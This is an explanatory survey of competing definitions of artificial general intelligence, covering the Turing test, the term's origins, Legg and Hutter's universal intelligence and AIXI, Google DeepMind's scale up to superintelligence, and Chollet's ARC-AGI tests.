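# Artificial general intelligence and its rivals: how researchers define and dispute the goal of AI research

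## What artificial general intelligence means and what definitions disagree about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with human-level ability across a broad range of tasks. Most people who use the term would accept that description, but it leaves open how broad the range has to be, which humans set the level, and what test a machine would have to pass. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) find no agreed definition on these points.

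The disagreement over what counts as AGI has become awkward now that several of the largest AI companies name it as their goal. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested in September 2026 that its newest model might mark AGI's arrival. The science journalist George Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that machines met some older definitions several years ago. By other definitions, they still lack essential abilities.

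### Narrow and general AI

AGI is usually explained by contrast with narrow AI, which means a system for one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that Deep Blue could not readily apply its skill to any other problem unless people reprogrammed much of it. They make the same complaint about Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To use Watson in insurance or a call centre, engineers would have had to rewrite much of it and score new data by hand, which Adams and colleagues liken to operating on an employee's brain whenever the job changes.

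A large language model is harder to classify. Engineers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, a task that on paper is as narrow as chess, but people use it to answer questions, write code, translate and much else. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that predicting the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and that users can ask a system with both to do an unlimited range of things. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced as early as 2023 that AGI had arrived, citing what models could do without direct training. The argument requires language to play a role in a model that it does not play in people, who can lose their speech to brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas accepts this, and holds that a model's linguistic and reasoning abilities are not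 separable in the way that people's are.

The examples reflect a distinction between generality, the breadth of tasks a system can do or learn, and level, how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. A system can also be far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, which researchers call a jagged profile. Many disputes over whether a present system is "general" are about how to score such a profile.

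### From the imitation game to company missions

The practice of using a test in place of a definition is older than the term AGI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) opened with the question of whether machines can think, but replaced it with a game. Answering it from the ordinary meaning of the words would require something like a Gallup poll, which Turing thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. Then a machine takes the man's place. If the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before, the machine has done as well as the man did. Turing had operationalised the question, which means turning a concept into a test whose result different people would agree on.

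In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of the Turing test in which judges chatted by text with a person and a program at once. The judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. The dispute over AGI continued as before, which suggests that most people in it cared about something other than imitation.

The British statistician I. J. Good set a much higher standard in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defining such a machine as one that far surpasses anything the cleverest person can do intellectually. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones. The modern term is superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all domains.

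Other researchers of that period thought mastering chess would require something close to general intelligence. Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, and as late as 1976 Good expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring ultraintelligence very close. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, collects these passages as a lesson in humility, because Deep Blue mastered chess without general intelligence. Newell and colleagues had recognized this possibility. They wrote that there might be a trick that is to chess what the wheel is to the human leg, superb at the job but uninformative about how people do it. The essay finds a similar trick in Google's early self-driving cars, which relied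 on high-precision maps the company had already made of almost every road they might use. A scientist of the 1960s who saw such a car might well have taken it for AGI.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which a program passes if it can do the jobs that people do for pay. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he says that progress could be measured by the fraction of these jobs that machines do acceptably. Nilsson added that the jobs only have to be automatable, not actually automated, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. In the abstract that Adams and colleagues reprint, he rejects piling up special-purpose programs and argues for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach any of thousands of jobs.

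The phrase "artificial general intelligence" was already in print by then. The earliest reported use is by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, in the 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which is mostly about molecular manufacturing and the arms race it might set off. Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can stand in for a person in practically any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

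The term spread from a different source. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. *Who coined the term “AGI”?* gives Goertzel's account that he emailed friends for a better title and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". (On another occasion Goertzel was unsure whether the suggestion came from Legg or from Peter Voss, who was also in the discussion.) Goertzel did not love the phrase but preferred it to "strong AI", the term the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. "Strong AI" implied that every existing program was "weak", and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General intelligence"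 also recalled the g factor, the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while an IBM explainer on AGI dates it to 2007. On this evidence, Gubrud used the term first, Legg probably came up with it independently, and Goertzel did most to make it known.

Goertzel also concedes that the word "general" is problematic, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problems than at others. The computer scientist Yann LeCun goes further and argues that no intelligence is general.

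For some years, the term AGI was used mainly by a small, unfashionable group. Goertzel recalls in Musser's article that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines looked like "a nutcase". The group held workshops and, from 2008, an annual conference. Companies later adopted the term and wrote their own definitions, with OpenAI defining it in terms of economic value. Fletcher and Vu Khan regard these company definitions as political instruments that each draw attention to certain abilities and legitimize a business model. The wording alone cannot prove a motive, but the definitions differ in ways that change what counts as success.

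### Where definitions differ

Definitions disagree about how broad a system's abilities must be. In 2025, Google DeepMind described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", while Microsoft describes the common view as AI that matches human performance at all tasks. A system that falls short at one task fails the second standard, but whether it meets the first depends on which tasks are counted. In practice, the tasks often come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Fletcher and Vu Khan object that benchmarks reward success on well-specified problems, whereas people show their intelligence most clearly when information is partial, norms are ambiguous and goals conflict. A benchmark can therefore cover fifty subjects and still test only well-specified problems.

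"Human-level" is also ambiguous. The comparison could be with the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person, an average over everybody, or even many people working together. MIRI faced this question when it tried to make Nilsson's test concrete. It suggested a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. Probably no single human could pass them all, so a machine that did would have a wider range of skills than any living person while being merely competent at each job. MIRI considered this requirement acceptable because many unusually able people could pass nearly any of the exams if they devoted a lifetime to it, and a machine that never sleeps and hardly forgets would train much faster. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Agüera y Arcas complains that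 many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence.

Some researchers see intelligence as the capacity to learn something new, so they hold that a machine could do everything on the list and reveal little about its intelligence if it had been trained on each item. Nilsson's educable systems reflect this view, as does the first requirement in Adams and colleagues, that a system take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it. Pei Wang, an AI researcher whom Fletcher and Vu Khan cite, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt while short of knowledge and resources, which excludes the calculator. Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers, applies the same standard to today's models and says that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. An employer or a regulator can reasonably focus on what a system can do, whatever it took to train. A forecaster has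 more reason to consider the training, because a skill that came from heavy practice on one task is poor evidence of how the system will do on the next.

Definitions also disagree about whether AGI must be able to do physical tasks. Goertzel and colleagues proposed a coffee test, based on a remark by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot enters an ordinary American house it has never seen, finds the coffee machine, works out the buttons and makes a cup. Google DeepMind's definition excludes such tasks with the word "cognitive", while Gubrud's, which mentions mines, and Nilsson's, which is based on jobs, include them. MIRI guessed in 2013 that the coffee test was probably easier than another of Goertzel's proposals, in which a robot enrols at a university, attends classes and earns a degree. But language models were passing university examinations while robots were still learning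 to work a coffee machine.

It is also unclear whether several programs working together can count as one general intelligence. MIRI imagined a "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs available, superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Individual people have uneven abilities too, but MIRI still did not consider the bundle generally intelligent, because it could not necessarily solve problems its makers had not foreseen or apply what it had learned in one domain to another. Current language models make the distinction less clear, since they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly. Anyone scoring such a system has to decide whether those tools are part of it, and short definitions rarely settle the question.

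Definitions also differ on conditions that have little to do with ability, such as cost, autonomy and actual use. A machine might do a job well but cost ten times the wage. It might also need a person to check every step, and a definition that requires "autonomous" systems would then exclude it. Autonomous systems are often called agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of their own actions, while a simple chatbot answers one message at a time. Nilsson did not require that machines actually be used. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, comes closer to requiring it with an "Economic Turing Test", which an agent passes if it does a job and an employer hires it without learning that it is a machine. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, and would apply it once agents could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

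In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three things that people conflate under the name AGI: technical capability, deployment in practice, and the transformation of society. They find that much of the apparent disagreement about AGI comes from such differences of meaning. A good deal of disagreement remains, though, and people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk from the same data.

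The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. Suppose a list contains 1,000 tasks that people do for a living, half at a desk and half with their hands. A system with no body does 450 of the 500 desk tasks as well as the typical worker, and 200 of them as well as the best. If AGI means matching typical workers at most cognitive tasks, the system qualifies, at 90%. If manual tasks also count, it fails, because it matches typical workers on only 45% of the list. It also fails if the definition covers only desk tasks but requires matching the best workers, which it does on 40% of them. People using different definitions could agree on all these scores and still disagree about whether the system is AGI, so more testing would not settle the dispute.

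It is therefore more useful to treat a definition of AGI as a proposal than as a discovery about what AGI really is. The cases that follow are all proposals, including those that would give up the term. The same three questions apply to each: what counts under it, how anyone would measure that, and what follows from adopting it.

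## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence and Google DeepMind's scale up to superintelligence

Universal intelligence is a measure of machine intelligence that makes no reference to human beings. Shane Legg, who probably gave Goertzel the phrase "artificial general intelligence", developed it with Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compared definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which it then expressed as an equation. Nearly two decades later, both men joined a larger group at Google DeepMind whose paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), used the equation to support a scale that runs from AGI through superintelligence to a theoretical limit.

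### From a sentence to an equation

In this theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. At each turn, the environment produces an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter used rewards instead of instructions because they did not want to assume that a machine understands language. A trainer likewise gives a dog treats because the dog would not understand an explanation of the trick. The same arrangement is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards.

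In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent learns this after some rounds and changes its guess.

How well an agent has done can depend on when the counting stops. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 per round from then on. After 100 rounds the explorer is far behind, with 36 points against 90. After 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900. Researchers usually handle this by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate, but someone has to pick the rate, and Legg and Hutter wanted a definition with no adjustable settings. They instead admitted only environments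 whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, so that each environment comes with its own balance between early and late rewards. The value $V$ of an agent $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ is then the total reward the agent can expect there:

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots\,]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward in the first round, $r_2$ the reward in the second, and so on, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the expected value, an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

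Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" consists of every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they could not all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ yields the same four numbers and then 58. Under this weighting, agents that look for simple patterns first will do better on average.

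Simplicity needs a measure too, and Legg and Hutter used Kolmogorov complexity, $K$: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros in a row have a low $K$, because a short loop can print them. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight, since a bit has two possible values, and the weight is therefore $2^{-K}$. The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is its value in each environment multiplied by that environment's weight, summed over the set $E$ of all the environments:

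$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

A toy case with only three environments, of 1, 2 and 3 bits, makes the arithmetic visible. Their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

| Agent | Value at 1 bit | Value at 2 bits | Value at 3 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| Specialist in the simplest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Specialist in the most complex | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |

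The generalist scores higher even though it is mediocre in every environment. Perfection in the most complex environment adds only a quarter as much to the score as perfection in the simplest. But the generalist's lead is small, and if it managed 0.57 instead of 0.6 in each environment, it would score just under 0.5 and lose. It would also lose to a specialist that was perfect in both of the simpler environments, which would score 0.75. The formula has no separate bonus for breadth. Breadth helps because an agent that neglects the simple environments gives up most of the available points.

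Deep Blue does badly on this measure for the same reason. The rules of chess take many bits to describe, so playing chess well adds very little to its score, and it gets almost no reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, repeats the best one 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. A version that remembers two steps back ranks higher, and one that also plans two steps ahead ranks higher still. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty, because an environment can have intricate rules and still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

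### AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score

Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this score, and called it AIXI. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the one it is in, and weights each by the same factor of $2^{-K}$, so simpler environments are more probable. After each observation it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then works through every possible future under every remaining hypothesis and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because it already picks an unfamiliar action when what it might learn is worth more, in expected reward, than the safe choice.

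Other agents can do better than AIXI in some environments. Legg and Hutter give the example of a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Answering "yes" wins the note and "no" loses it, until the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who answers "yes". An intelligent player who has learned the pattern dies, while a less intelligent one who never noticed it may survive. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer because it was the best bet on the evidence. AIXI is optimal in that sense, because no agent does better on average over all environments when simple ones are given more weight.

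No computer can run AIXI, because finding the shortest program for something requires knowing which of the shorter candidates ever finish running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine that. Even if $K$ were available, there would be too many possible futures to work through in practice. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. AIXI also cannot represent itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is itself incomputable. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses this.

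Genewein and colleagues also see a link between AIXI and current practice. AIXI combines a universal predictor with planning. Training a very large model to predict text from the whole internet can be viewed as a limited approximation of the predictor, and adding search, planning and tools would then supply the planning component. They take this as some reason to think today's methods could advance AI considerably, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also say that modern AI did not mainly grow out of this theory.

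### Objections to the measure

Legg and Hutter define $K$ relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and a description that is short on one such machine may be long on another. Any of these machines can simulate any other using a translation program, so changing the machine alters $K$ by at most the length of the translator. That constant is negligible for many purposes, but $K$ is an exponent in the formula, so a 10-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

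If a different reference machine made the toy case's 1-bit environment take 3 bits and its 3-bit environment take 1, the two specialists would swap their scores of 0.5 and 0.125, while the generalist would still score 0.525. Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings could shift in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents, provided the reference machine was simple. The generalist illustrates why, since its score stays the same.

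Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly the measure can fail without that proviso. They took an AIXI built for one reference machine and designed an environment in which its first action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever. They then chose a second reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. Measured with that machine, AIXI scores close to 0, and any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. They also proved that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine puts its score very close to the maximum.

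A program that only predicts avoids this problem, because the wrong reference machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes before the evidence corrects it, but an agent may never gather that evidence. Leike and Hutter describe starting beliefs under which any departure from a given routine very probably leads to "hell", a state with no further reward. An AIXI with those beliefs keeps to the routine as long as its rewards are tolerable, so it never learns that the danger isn't real.

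Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one to use instead. Markus Müller tried to derive the weights from how easily machines simulate one another and found that no stable answer exists. Requiring the chosen machine to have a short translator to some trusted machine leaves open which machine to trust. The proofs undermine Legg and Hutter's claim that the measure depends on no subjective criteria, though they don't show that sensible choices of machine produce silly rankings.

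Another complaint is that nobody can use the measure, because $K$ is incomputable. Legg and Hutter answer with a comparison to randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern, and no finite set of tests can establish that. If statisticians defined randomness as passing certain tests, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. They argue that it is better to define the concept itself and accept that every test of it will be imperfect. The argument also counts against definitions of AGI that consist of a list of benchmarks, because developers can train for them.

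They also sketched a test in which a computer would generate environments at random, let the agent act in each, and weight the results by program length. The testers would need a computable substitute for $K$, such as one that counts a program's running time as well as its length. The earlier C-Test, which researchers had tried on people, used a related idea to grade letter puzzles by complexity. For example, "a, d, g, j" continues with "m" and has complexity 9. But the C-Test examines only the ability to spot patterns and does not require the subject to act. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) made a preliminary attempt at a practical version for testing agents. Any such test replaces the original weights with others, so its designers must make the choices that the definition was meant to avoid.

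The measure also ignores the resources an agent uses. Wang's definition, which requires an intelligent system to cope with scarce resources, would count efficiency toward intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that a rat with human-level problem-solving would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They apply the same reasoning to the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up answers in a gigantic table. Its method would not matter to them if it really succeeded across a huge range of environments.

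The objection that matters most for AGI is that the sum includes endless tasks nobody cares about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. No passenger would want AIXI at the wheel, because it would start with no knowledge of Earth, while Google's driving system was useless in most other environments but knew about roads. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered where people would come on their scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so people might score no better than some simple learning algorithms. (They also dismissed an appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which applies when all environments count equally.)

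Genewein and colleagues offer two remedies. Researchers could limit the sum to tasks of present or future human interest, but they would lose many of the theory's guarantees. Or they could choose a reference machine on which the environments people care about have short descriptions. The second remedy makes use of the dependence on a reference machine, but somebody has to decide which environments people care about. Researchers who propose other definitions disagree about this same decision, and here it would be hidden in the choice of a machine.

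### Google DeepMind's three levels

*From AGI to ASI* appeared in June 2026 and has since been revised, most recently in November. It takes from the Legg-Hutter score the idea of a continuum of intelligence with a known upper end, and marks three levels on that continuum. It does not use the score literally or calculate it for existing systems.

They use AGI to mean a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, a standard they take from an earlier DeepMind scheme of levels. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, because current models already are, though those models lack generality. Artificial superintelligence has to outdo large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This excludes DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which are superhuman only at the board game Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins.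 Beyond superintelligence they place Universal AI, which is AIXI, as a limit that real systems can approach but never reach.

Genewein and colleagues use a thought experiment to make the middle level more concrete. A superintelligence should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. It should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. With 20,000 experts, that means doing 200,000 person-years of work in a year or less.

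The 2010 date keeps the standard of human performance from moving as better tools make people more capable. Without a cutoff date, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it. The authors judge that a group with 2010 technology and only ten years could not do that.

They considered instead defining superintelligence by "human obsolescence", the point at which a system does virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. They rejected this partly because it could be a much higher standard, since people might still add something useful to a system far into the superhuman range. They also thought it could wrongly suggest that humans would be obsolete in every sense. Even if humans could add no more thinking, they would still be needed to get the system to produce results that humans find worthwhile.

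The report describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could operate together. Developers could continue to scale up computing power, data and models. They could find methods that depart from today's practice of training large models to make predictions. Many AGI agents could form a collective with abilities that none of them has alone. AI systems could also speed up AI research, including the research that produces their successors. If the recent pace continues to the end of the decade, effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms, would grow a thousandfold. Nobody knows how much more capable this would make AI systems. Self-improvement could in theory make progress accelerate without limit, though in nature accelerating growth usually levels off.

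According to *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary of the report, co-author Alexander Lerchner suspects an "abstraction barrier", meaning that current systems recombine concepts people have already formed and have no means of discovering wholly new ones. A modern model trained only on the science from before Newton would struggle to arrive at general relativity, however much data it had. If Lerchner is right, more of the same training would not move a system smoothly up the scale.

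### Bostrom's lower bar and the appeal to a continuum

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term widely known, set a lower standard by comparing the machine with the best human brains in practically every field. *ASI as the New God* (2024) repeats the comparison and includes science, wisdom and social abilities among the fields. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" belongs with this older standard. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) formalises Good's definition as a comparison with each person individually, whereas DeepMind compares the machine with an organised body of experts.

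A system could be much better than every living expert in their own field and still be unable to match what the world's chemists achieve together in ten years. Bostrom would call this system superintelligent, but Genewein and colleagues would place it between AGI and superintelligence, in the same range as a system that only equals human experts in every field.

In practice, a system might move quickly from the lower standard to the higher one. Engineers can copy a program perfectly, along with everything it has learned, and Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies. Given enough computers, copies of a system that beat every individual expert could therefore staff a whole research field within days. Whether they then met the higher standard would depend on how well they worked together, on how far they shared the same blind spots, and on experiments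 that can't be sped up.

Genewein and colleagues do not think the exact boundaries matter much. Intelligence is a continuum under the Legg-Hutter measure, so it is enough for them that superintelligence lies well above AGI. This is reasonable for their subject, because researchers can study whether more computing power or better coordination among agents could take AI from one level to a much higher one without knowing precisely where either level begins.

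The continuum is less helpful in the dispute over what AGI is. Ranking systems on a single line requires a weight for every task, and people disagree about the weights. In the toy case, changing the reference machine reversed the order of the two specialists. Real systems have uneven abilities, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, so whether a model that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at long projects ranks above the median human depends on how much each counts. The Legg-Hutter weights cannot settle this, since Legg and Hutter did not know where to put humans on their own scale. When Genewein and colleagues describe their levels, they drop that scale and return to human medians, expert groups and tasks of human interest.

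A continuum still needs thresholds. Blood alcohol is continuous too, but traffic law has to set a limit. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) describes what lies beyond AGI as increasingly a matter for empirical research and governance, and both need levels that evaluators can check. DeepMind's bar for superintelligence is hard to check because nobody can assemble 20,000 experts, take away every tool invented since 2010 and wait ten years. An evaluator could instead test a system on problems that a whole research field had failed to solve in a decade. Solving some of them would be strong evidence of superiority in those fields, but the definition requires superiority in virtually all fields.

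Forecasts also depend on how superintelligence is defined. *ASI as the New God* reports the researcher Tom Davidson's estimate that AI would need less than a year to go from doing practically all the cognitive tasks of a human professional to surpassing humans at practically all of them. That estimate uses something close to Bostrom's standard, so it doesn't directly apply to DeepMind's. The definition also matters for the campaign to prohibit superintelligence. A ban that adopted DeepMind's definition would let developers build a system that outperformed every living scientist individually, as long as a large enough team of them could still beat it.

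## Chollet's definition by learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on what an agent achieves, whatever knowledge or practice went into it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he published a set of puzzles to test for it. The puzzles grew into a series of tests called ARC-AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the third of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, reported the score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and added that it was not claiming the model was AGI.

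### Why skill is not enough

Chollet says developers can "buy" skill at a task without making a system any better at handling new ones. They can build in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or supply practice. OpenAI trained its program OpenAI Five on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. But within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions had found strategies that beat it reliably. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with an unfamiliar character at the first attempt.

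With unlimited data, a developer could build a game-playing program that stores a good move for each of a vast number of situations and looks up the nearest match. Legg and Hutter would disregard the method if the program succeeded in enough environments, as they did with Block's conversation machine. For Chollet, the program has almost no intelligence, however well it plays, because it is useless in any situation unlike the stored ones.

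Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a good player must have learned it, with an ability they could also have used to learn many other things. When engineers write a chess program, they are the ones using that ability. Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

### The definition and its formula

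Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is the relevant information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test departs from what the system practised. For a single task, the formula comes down to this:

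$$\text{intelligence} \approx \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Chollet then averages over all the tasks in the scope, with more weight for those that people value more.

Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this one relies on Kolmogorov complexity. It measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty as fractions of the shortest program that does a task well enough. Priors are the fraction that the system effectively contains at the outset. Experience is the fraction that each round of practice could have taught it, added up over all the rounds. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction still missing after combining the initial system with the simplest program that handles the practice rounds perfectly. If nothing is missing, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, because it required no adaptation.

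Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. The fast learner absorbs all the useful information in each example and needs 10 examples, for a total experience of 0.8. The slow learner absorbs only part of each example and needs 100. Information it misses counts as new when it appears again, so its experience adds up to, say, 3.8. The fast learner scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5, and the slow one scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.125. By this measure the fast learner is four times as intelligent, although the two would get the same result on a final test. A third system whose developers had built in the whole solution would score zero, because its generalisation difficulty would be zero.

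Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, is incomputable. He offered it as a guide for research and test design rather than as the one true definition.

Chollet disagreed with Legg and Hutter about scope, arguing that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet therefore rejected universal intelligence as a goal and proposed measuring machines on the tasks that people can learn. Someone still has to decide how much each task is worth, but that decision is explicit in his formula, whereas in Legg and Hutter's it would be implicit in the choice of a reference machine.

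*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue that discusses Chollet's paper. One speaker grants that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiency. The definition has still been influential. LeCun and three colleagues borrowed from it in 2026 when they proposed their own target, superhuman adaptable intelligence.

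### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet called his puzzles the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. A test-taker sees about three pairs of grids made of coloured squares. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains a diagonal line and a red obstacle, and in the second grid the line extends until it hits the obstacle and bounces off. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and must draw the second, choosing its size and getting every square right. Chollet allowed three attempts.

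The puzzles contain no words or familiar symbols. Chollet wanted them to require only "core knowledge", the assumptions that some developmental psychologists think people are born with, such as that objects persist and move as wholes, and that some things act on purpose. If all test-takers start with similar assumptions, differences in their results should reflect differences in learning. He made the puzzles by hand and kept 200 of the 1,000 secret so that nobody could practise on them.

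The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, lasted about five years. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that the winners of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the secret puzzles with a program that tried combinations of handwritten operations until one fitted the examples. Training larger language models on more text did little to raise scores. By 2024 the best contest entry had reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model keeps learning during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, also made rapid progress, and ARC Prize (2025) says the test pinpointed when such reasoning systems arrived.

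ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required longer reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence, and people needed about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The winning contest entry that year scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Contest entries must run offline on modest hardware, so they usually lag behind commercial systems. By March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, AI systems had effectively saturated both tests, scoring too close to the maximum to show much further progress.

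ARC Prize also began to suspect that some of this skill came from training on large numbers of ARC-style puzzles. A reasoning model can generate such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. In 2019 Chollet had recommended that tests avoid tasks for which developers could generate new data at will, and he thought handmade puzzles would prevent this. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the numbers in the grids to the usual ARC colours, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that the training data contained ARC puzzles, but it does not show how much of the score came from them.

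ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares, and the player can press a few keys or click on a square. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody explains the rules or how to win, so the player has to find out by experiment. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize published only 25 of the 135 games and made the hidden ones harder and different, so that practice on the public games would help only a little.

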